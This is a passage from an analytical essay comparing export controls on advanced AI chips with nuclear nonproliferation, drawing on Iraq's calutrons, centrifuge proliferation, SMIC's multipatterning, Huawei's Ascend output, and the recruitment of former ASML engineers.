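Chips are also less uniform than weapon-grade uranium, a kilogram of which is much the same whether it comes from Pakistan or France. Patel estimates that two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell, differ about twentyfold in performance when running the same Chinese models at 100 words or word-parts a second. Yet both use the same process node, and their raw calculating speeds differ by only two or three times. Much of the gap comes from the connections between chips, because a large model runs on many at once. A count of finished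 chips can therefore be a poor measure of what a state can do with them.

For chipmaking, the formula also requires information that outsiders rarely have. Before June 2025, the IAEA published Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and analysts knew the approximate capacity of its centrifuges. For a chipmaker, they need the yield, memory supply and packaging capacity, most of which are commercial secrets. They also have to identify what limits production, which can change within a year or two. Packaging held back the industry in early 2025, and Patel expects EUV machines to become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029.

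### Chips age, but fissile material keeps

U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and plutonium-239 has one of about 24,000 years. Plutonium also contains some Pu-241, which has a half-life of only 14.35 years and decays into americium, so a state may have to purify old plutonium or replace weapon parts. But the material remains usable for decades, so a state that makes enough for ten bombs still has that stockpile after it closes its plant.

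A stock of chips loses value because some fail and newer ones are better. Patel says the investor Michael Burry puts the useful life of an AI processor at three years or less, while cloud companies commonly assume about five. Patel also says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising prices by 50 to 100%. He calculates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, the rental price of an H100 would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027.

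Patel has seen AI companies sign contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. He argues that an H100 is worth more now than three years ago because new chips are scarce and better models have made each old chip more productive. His argument applies even more strongly to a state under export controls, which has less chance to replace its old chips. Export controls may therefore extend the useful life of the chips that a state already has.

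The state would still fall behind. If performance triples every two years, then in two years a chip bought today will do a third as much as a new one, and in four years a ninth as much. Falling behind matters less to a state that wants a fixed capability, such as running an existing model for its own agencies, than to one that wants to compete with the leading AI companies.

Ageing also limits how many chips a state can accumulate. If each one lasts five years, the hypothetical state's output of 100,000 a month can sustain at most 6 million working chips, and the number starts to fall as soon as production drops. Suppliers who cut off its memory or spare parts would reduce its total over the following years, even if they acted late. Late action against a uranium programme leaves the existing stock untouched. The IAEA believes Iran's enriched uranium is still in the country, although the attacks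 of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the plants that produced it.

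## Can a denied state take another route?

When suppliers refuse to sell a state the best technology, it can use a worse one that they control less tightly. Iraq did this in the 1980s with an enrichment method the United States had abandoned long before. China is doing it now by making AI chips without EUV machines.

### Iraq's calutrons

A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of U-235 more sharply than that of the heavier U-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States used this process for the Hiroshima bomb (Gsponer, 2001, *Iraq's calutrons*). American plants then switched to gaseous diffusion, which cost less to run, and the government declassified much of the calutron data.

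Iraq chose enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the programme, had worked with accelerators and magnets in Europe, and Iraq had hydroelectric capacity that often went unused. His team built prototypes at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors were already checking two reactors. In 1986 Iraq hired a Yugoslav state company to build a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and later used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat.

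Davis and Kay, who inspected the sites after the 1991 war, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that all of Iraq's nuclear weapons work from 1981 to 1991 cost perhaps $5–10 billion. It involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. They estimated that Tarmiya alone would have cost $2–3 billion.

Iraq's spending produced very little enriched uranium. When the war began in January 1991, Tarmiya was running 8 of its planned 70 large separators. Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha and 685 grams at 3% at Tarmiya, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together these contained about 67 grams of U-235, less than 0.3% of the IAEA's significant quantity.

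The finished plant could have made much more. Davis and Kay calculated that it would produce 15–30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year at full design performance. *EMIS Procurement* (2003), a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, gives 10–15 kg a year, starting in the mid-1990s. Davis and Kay also put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, which looks too short. Iraq was installing about one separator a month, so after 30 months it would have had fewer than 40 of the 70, and those already running were performing below design. But it had 17 more in assembly and might have sped up installation.

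Iraq also tried to shorten the wait by asking Brazil for about five tonnes of low-enriched uranium outside IAEA controls. Feeding it to the separators would have more than tripled their output, because most of the separative work would already have been done. Iraq said Brazil declined.

Calutrons use far more electricity than centrifuges. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation. A modern centrifuge plant making 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would need about 5,000 SWU, which takes less than 30 kilowatts. Even if Tarmiya never drew its full supply, it would have used thousands of times as much power for the same product.

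### Why outsiders missed them

Calutrons need magnets, power supplies and vacuum pumps, which also had ordinary uses in research and industry. In the 1980s no government controlled these parts as nuclear goods. Iraq still took care to keep its orders unremarkable. For example, it bought rough iron castings from European foundries and machined them into magnet parts at home. Iraq avoided export controls this way but still depended on foreign suppliers, and *EMIS Procurement* concludes that the programme would have needed further imports to continue.

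Intelligence agencies and independent experts had dismissed calutrons as too inefficient for anyone to revive. They also failed to allow for modern electronics, which let Iraq's engineers keep the machines running more of the time. The IAEA checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. It had the power to demand special inspections but had never used it, and no member state had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq.

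Outsiders found the programme partly by luck. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment. Their reaction showed that the site mattered, and bombers later destroyed it, but analysts still thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. In May 1991 a defector described a huge calutron project. On 28 June, Iraqi guards fired on inspectors who were photographing about 100 trucks carrying the equipment away. Iraq then admitted that it had built the calutrons.

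Gsponer, a physicist, writes that he had worked out Iraq's plans in 1979, two years before other accounts date the decision. He published the claim long after the fact, but it still suggests that the clues were visible to someone who thought the method plausible.

Better export-control lists alone would not have stopped Iraq, because it also had a centrifuge programme, for which it obtained special steel, rotors and machine tools that governments did control. In 1992, largely in response to Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed its first list of dual-use goods, so a state that tried to copy the calutron programme today would face restrictions on more of its purchases.

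### Other ways to get fissile material

Iraq explored several routes at once. It secretly irradiated fuel and separated about 3 grams of plutonium from it, which was a useful experiment, but a bomb needs kilograms. It also studied two chemical methods of enrichment and did some early laser research. It rejected gaseous diffusion partly because the purchases would have attracted attention. These projects competed for people and money, and according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq let one lapse in 1988 because calutrons had priority.

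After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to use the highly enriched uranium it already held under IAEA safeguards. Outsiders learned of it only after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995, according to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

South Africa found another route by developing its own aerodynamic enrichment process. The process used far more electricity than centrifuges, but it produced enough HEU for six bombs, which the country gave up around 1990. Laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to affect U-235 but not U-238, could eventually allow smaller plants, but several countries have worked on it for decades without bringing a commercial plant into operation.

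### Printing fine patterns with older machines

China's main way round the EUV ban is multipatterning. An immersion DUV machine working close to its physical limit can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. To get lines 40 nm apart, a fab can split the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The fab can also print one set of lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and remove the originals, which leaves two walls of film for every line. Repeating this process halves the spacing again.

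TSMC's first 7 nm process also used no EUV, so the method is proven at that node, but it requires more exposures as the patterns get finer. Fedasiuk and Torres write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a fab has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. If the 80 steps count each layer once, this adds 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45%. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC. This increase is larger than 15 to 45%, probably because many of the less critical layers run on cheaper machines and don't count towards the immersion hours.

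Every extra exposure adds more coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, and another pattern to align. If each of 30 extra steps ruined 1% of the remaining chips, only 74% would survive.

Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that the 5 nm process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, a working chip from SMIC would cost nearly six times as much. An industry official quoted by The Korea Herald said that with so many exposures "the economics simply don't work", though the cost matters less to a government willing to pay the difference.

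SMIC has kept improving but still trails TSMC. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's newest mass-production process, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found density gains but a significant gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5 to 7 nm-class processes until at least 2030.

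Like Iraq's calutrons, multipatterning avoids one controlled item but still depends on foreign goods. Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an expert who says ASML has to service such machines about every six months. A ban on servicing could therefore damage the existing fleet as well as stop its growth.

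### Smaller dies and older nodes

A company with poor yields can divide a processor into smaller dies, often called chiplets, and join them in one package. A defect then ruins less silicon. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's small phone chips work. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies, using the yield formula for random defects and a standard 300 mm wafer.

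| Die | Area | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 |

Huawei's Ascend AI chips have two processor dies each, so a wafer would provide enough dies for about 25 of the 950, the 2026 model, but only 7 of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies because of yield. Splitting 800 mm² of silicon into two dies also makes a package much cheaper, since a wafer provides 25 working pairs of 400 mm² dies but only 8 of the larger single dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that small dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

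Chiplets have drawbacks, since data moves more slowly between dies than within one, and a larger package has more connections that can fail. Nvidia also joins two dies in each Blackwell chip, but its dies are larger and denser than Huawei's. As Patel points out, most packaging methods that work with 7 nm dies also work with 3 nm ones, so they don't help Huawei catch up unless it uses them better than its competitors do.

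Huawei hopes to go further by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first folded phone chip is in mass production with 53.5% higher transistor density, according to company figures in Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). The method is much harder to use for AI chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, about half of the two-layer stacks made from phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

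Patel argued that comparing chips by calculation speed understates the disadvantage of older nodes, because it leaves out the movement of data between chips. His interviewer had noted that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, while a Blackwell chip does a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. But data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A weaker chip holds less of the model, so more of the data has to take the slower paths.

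### Huawei's large clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks, so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable NVL72 system connects 72 chips in one rack. On paper, it would take about 490 Ascend 950s to match the calculating speed of 72 of Nvidia's B300 chips at their lowest precision.

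This route takes more electricity and floor space, and it has more parts that can break. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 drew about four times as much power as an NVL72 with Blackwell chips and did less than twice as many calculations. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries, because it is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States, according to CNAS.

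Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of these systems with 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips, which is plausible given how many 910Cs Huawei has made.

Larger systems may be less effective than their size implies. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, which is too many for that, so software will have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software has been a weak point. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

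### How much can SMIC produce?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected it to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. But in February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's whole output at 7 nm and 5 nm at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The sources described a goal of 100,000 within one to two years and a more ambitious goal to add another 500,000 by 2030.

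Part of the gap may arise because a fab can process more wafers than it does. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a CSIS report that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, with a yield of about 20%. Wccftech calculates that this would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, or nearly 5 million a year. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, many of them with dies from TSMC, so SMIC either had much less capacity or used most of it for something else.

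SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 does not settle the question. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, attributes the unexpectedly strong demand to products such as power, memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is also starting 7 nm production and should make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026).

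Even the low estimate is probably enough for Huawei's newest chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. At yields of 20 to 35%, SMIC would have to process only about 3,600 to 6,200 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. A shortage would affect other designers more. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than chip design.

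### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Chinese-made HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI similarly estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but this is not independent confirmation because it uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese memory production.

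The rest of the chips in Epoch AI's total use memory from other sources. About 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. This version suits the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's text, because that stage depends less on memory bandwidth. Another 510,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusual revenue at two distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative.

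Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that would be only 800,000 chips, so the target is further from Epoch AI's figure than it looks.

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total computing power. Nvidia's production for the year will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. Including other Chinese designers would not raise the total much, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production.

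### Does the detour lead to the same place?

A slow route to fissile material yields the same product as a fast one, so South Africa was able to build a nuclear arsenal with an inefficient enrichment process. A chip made by multipatterning, however, costs more and performs worse than the best chip available, which keeps improving. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak performance per chip will grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei would have to improve quickly even to keep its lag at three to four years.

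Iraq's experience complicates the comparison, because a slow alternative route to fissile material is valuable only if the state finishes it. Iraq spent ten years and billions of dollars to produce 67 grams of U-235, in uranium enriched far below weapon grade and useless for a bomb. The longer the work takes, the more chances others have to discover or destroy the plant, and Iraq lost both of its plants in a war that began for other reasons.

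A state that takes another route to advanced chips can benefit before it catches up. Huawei's first poor chips could run AI models, and every improvement in yield gives it more of them. It can also sell the chips, which helps fund the next generation. Another route to chips is therefore less likely than a nuclear one to fail completely, though it is also less likely to match the product made by the usual route.

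### Could enough inferior chips be enough?

CNAS argues that China can narrow the gap by deploying less advanced chips in large numbers. Considering fabrication alone, this is possible in principle. Matching Nvidia's estimated 2026 output would take about 46 million Ascend 950s. At yields of 20 to 35%, SMIC and other Chinese fabs would need to process roughly 150,000 to 265,000 wafers a month. That is several times any estimate of current capacity but well below Beijing's reported goal for 2030.

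Memory makes the plan much harder. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei's output that year would equal 12 to 18 million H100s. This is only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but half to three-quarters of Nvidia's production in 2026. A state could do a great deal with that much computing power, even if its rivals had more.

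Better software could reduce the number of chips needed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms have already undermined hardware as a permanent chokepoint, and cites DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models. However, DeepSeek returned to Nvidia hardware for training, so its success shows that a company can do well with fewer good chips, not that Huawei's strategy of using many poor ones can work. Companies with more chips can also adopt these algorithms.

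Patel thinks the outcome depends on how soon AI brings large economic returns. If they come quickly, American companies can reinvest them in more computing power before China has built its supply chain. If they take until 2035, he sees no reason why China could not catch up.

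## How much of the barrier is know-how that people carry?

A denied state that obtains a machine, or a full set of drawings for one, still needs people who can make it work. Some of what those people know is tacit knowledge, which they gained by practice and can't fully put into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy from a document or computer file. If a chokepoint depends heavily on tacit knowledge, stolen documents alone are less useful, but suppliers have to worry about who hires their engineers.

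Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, but other laboratories often failed to build one without someone who had worked at Berkeley. Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Such skill can later be built into the equipment, and today a company can buy an accelerator. ASML's customers likewise buy much of its skill in the form of a machine, but a state that cannot buy the machine has to develop that skill itself.

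### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A state that wanted them again would face a task closer to reinventing than copying them.

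They base their case on the history of weapon programmes and on designers' recollections. In The Independent, they recall that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. According to Dennis, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill.

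Some of the historical evidence is less clear. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all of Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests still failed. But its designers were trying new materials and techniques rather than copying a known bomb. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. However, much of that time went into building an industry to make fissile material.

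The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded with their first nuclear test, so inexperience did not keep any of them from getting the bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, a smaller role than MacKenzie and Spinardi give it.

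The uninvention argument is mainly about designing weapons, but suppliers concentrate on fissile material, so the gas centrifuge is a better test of how much tacit knowledge strengthens a chokepoint.

### How Zippe's centrifuge spread

In the summer of 1946, Manfred von Ardenne, a German physicist working for the Soviet bomb programme, had Gernot Zippe moved from a Soviet detention camp to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea (Nuclear Engineering International). Austrian and German captives worked there with Soviet scientists, and by 1953 they had a successful centrifuge. The Soviet Union sent the captives home in 1956.

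R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, writes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that the released scientists remembered the basic principles, which reached three more countries within about a year. American intelligence officers interviewed one of the men, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers learned the main ideas from one in a long conversation at a conference. Zippe then went to Virginia and rebuilt the machine for the US Atomic Energy Commission.

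The commission released Zippe's reports to the public because it doubted the design's potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. The United States had tried to restrict centrifuges before, stopping a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil in 1954 (National Security Archive, 2015). In 1960 it persuaded other Western governments to classify their research, but the reports were already circulating widely. Within a decade, nine countries had successful programmes.

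For about four years, then, a state that wanted the Soviet design had to find someone who had worked on it, but after that it could start from a document.

### Kemp's count of centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. He draws on histories of national programmes, once-secret American and British government studies, and his interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

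Published accounts differ on Kemp's numbers. His own chapter counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 started with simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and 14 developed them far enough to make weapon material without foreign assistance. MIT News' *3 Questions* and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) refer to 21 programmes, perhaps because they include one that failed. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 managed without outside help (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). The figures of 14 and 20 are safer because Kemp gives them himself.

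According to Kemp, almost all the centrifuge programmes that began after 1960 started from Zippe's reports, so the 14 countries did not each invent the centrifuge. They managed without foreign engineers or parts, which is what matters for export controls, but they had a published starting point, and no comparable document exists for EUV lithography.

Kemp writes that groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one to two years. Australia's programme began in 1965 with two engineers. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the estimate in Kemp's article that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year. By comparison, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak.

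Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. When the United States designed its controls in the 1950s, building a centrifuge required the best engineering and manufacturing tools of the time. The basic machine has hardly changed since, while ordinary industry has improved in most countries. He still sees some value in controls. As Jenkins notes, they force a state to find and fix its own faults, which takes time, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines.

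The evidence is strongest for industrial countries. Kemp's list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden and Australia, but their success is weak evidence of what a poor state could do. Brazil, India and Pakistan better support his claim that many developing countries could succeed too, but there are fewer of them. A country with a working prototype would also need more time to build a plant. In an old American study described by the National Security Archive, Union Carbide estimated that a country like Sweden would need about five years to produce HEU with centrifuges, that one like Brazil would need six and a half, and that one like Egypt would need eight years and help from an industrial state. The task is probably easier today because engineering skills have spread.

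### Did management fail instead?

At least half of the nuclear weapon programmes launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and even the successful ones have generally taken much longer than expected, according to Hymans's *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (2012). Programmes should be succeeding faster if the technology has become easier, but Hymans argues in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay adapted from the book, that they often fail on their own. He blames bad management, especially by political leaders who interfere with their scientists.

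Iraq is one of his main cases. In his account, as summarised in a Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013), the programme was slowly making headway until Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took it over in May 1987. Kamel disrupted the organisation, intimidated scientists and switched from calutrons to centrifuges. The switch exposed Iraq to foreign scrutiny because he relied on black-market suppliers. It cannot have been complete, since Iraq was still installing calutrons at Tarmiya when the war began in 1991. Kamel more likely divided the programme's people and money between the two methods.

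Kemp agrees that a state has to know how to run a research programme, but he finds only one or two cases, Libya and possibly Iraq, where a state's own institutions seem to have held it back. He and Hymans disagree partly because they count different things. Kemp counts Sweden as a success because it developed centrifuges, though it never used them to build a bomb. Hymans looks at weapon projects, which have more stages and more ways to fail.

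North Korea built the bomb, so dictatorship by itself does not ruin a programme. The two explanations are also compatible. Kemp points out that technical barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. A badly run programme may lose years over a missing part that a well-run one could work round. Export controls may therefore delay a disorganised state much longer than a competent one.

### What could Khan's customers do with drawings and parts?

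In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He saw classified designs in 1974. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that the partner gave Khan wide access because it was rushing to install a German machine. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with design information and the names of suppliers.

Kemp suspects that the theft slowed Pakistan down. The drawings were for an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing information. Pakistan's engineers had to compromise, and their centrifuge performed worse than the simpler machines most independent programmes developed. Nobody can test how Pakistan would have done without the theft, and some of Kemp's evidence comes from the programme's former head, who may have had reason to play down Khan's contribution. Even if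 the drawings didn't help, the list of suppliers was probably useful.

Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran told the IAEA that it began its programme in 1985 and received blueprints in about 1987. It also bought around 2,000 components, and suppliers are believed to have trained its staff. Yet Iran was still building its first large plant in 2002. If Kemp is right that a small team can build a prototype in two years, Iran might have done better to design a simple machine itself.

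Libya is the clearest case of a customer with parts but little experience. It had been interested in enrichment since the early 1980s and had hired a European expert, but by its own account it never produced a working centrifuge. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. It then ordered 10,000 of a newer type, along with equipment for a precision workshop. IAEA inspectors examined the components and the workshop equipment in January 2004 and found everything still in its boxes.

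Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, only 13 months after the large shipments started, so it had little time to use them. But it had owned the first batch for more than six years. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan promised, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

Iraq and South Africa got more from outsiders because experienced German engineers helped them. Kemp judges these to be the only two cases in which foreign assistance was both sound and early enough to give a state a useful centrifuge capability sooner. Drawings and parts seem to help mainly states that already have, or can hire, engineers able to correct errors in them.

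### Liang Mong-song's moves between chipmakers

Chipmakers also lose know-how when experienced people change employers. The best-known example is Liang Mong-song, who joined TSMC in 1992 and became one of its senior research managers. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had begun production at 14 nm, ahead of TSMC's comparable process, and had won some of Apple's orders.

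Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017, and the company started 14 nm production two years later. He submitted a resignation letter in 2020 but stayed. In the letter, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, and that the same work would take most companies ten years or more.

Liang wrote the letter during a boardroom dispute, so he had a motive to stress his own importance. SMIC also had advantages besides Liang, since it could buy ASML's immersion machines and knew from TSMC's example that a fab could reach 7 nm without EUV. It had also drawn on TSMC's know-how long before Liang arrived. SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million in 2005 and $200 million plus shares in 2009 to settle two trade-secrets suits.

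Both Samsung and SMIC already had factories and thousands of engineers when Liang joined. He appears to have saved them years of trial and error. But his experience has not made up for SMIC's lack of EUV machines, and SMIC still trails TSMC.

A case from the memory industry shows even more clearly that stolen know-how is of little use without equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC had been developing DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up. In 2018 the US government cut Jinhua off from American equipment, and its plans for mass production collapsed. UMC pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to a trade-secret offence involving Micron's DRAM technology, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. CXMT, which had equipment, was in a better position to benefit from leaks. In 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT.

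### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, though it had not yet made working chips. The report relies heavily on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, who said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

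Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and so faced fewer professional constraints. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. He then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts working abroad bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Two engineers still at ASML told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

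The project also tries to turn the veterans' skill into something others can learn. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines. A camera over each desk records the work, and those who reassemble a part successfully earn a bonus. This should work best for mechanical parts, because putting a mirror back in its mount does not teach a worker how Zeiss polished it.

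The project is furthest behind in optics. The people who spoke to Reuters said the prototype trailed ASML's machines largely because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. The recruits include Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources and whose team in Shanghai has filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months, but Reuters mentions none from Zeiss. An ASML engineer knows what the mirrors have to do and how to align them, but probably not how to make them, since ASML buys them.

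Secrecy may slow the work further. Huawei, which coordinates much of the effort, keeps its teams apart, and one person said the teams do not know what the others are doing. This protects the project from leaks but makes it harder for engineers to trace a fault from one part of the machine to another. The Manhattan Project succeeded under similar restrictions, so they need not make this project fail.

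### Rules on people

Governments can stop a 180-tonne machine at the border much more easily than they can stop a retired engineer from taking a job. The broadest attempt to restrict who can work for chipmakers is part of the American chip controls of October 2022. American citizens, permanent residents and companies must get a licence before helping certain Chinese fabs make advanced chips, even if none of the equipment is American. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese fabs within days. But the rule does not cover a Dutch or Taiwanese engineer working outside the United States.

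Taiwan has placed stricter limits on its own citizens. Since 2022 its law has set prison terms of up to 12 years for passing core technologies to China, and people who work on such technologies with substantial state funding need permission to travel there. In 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, on suspicion of recruiting engineers illegally, in some cases through front companies.

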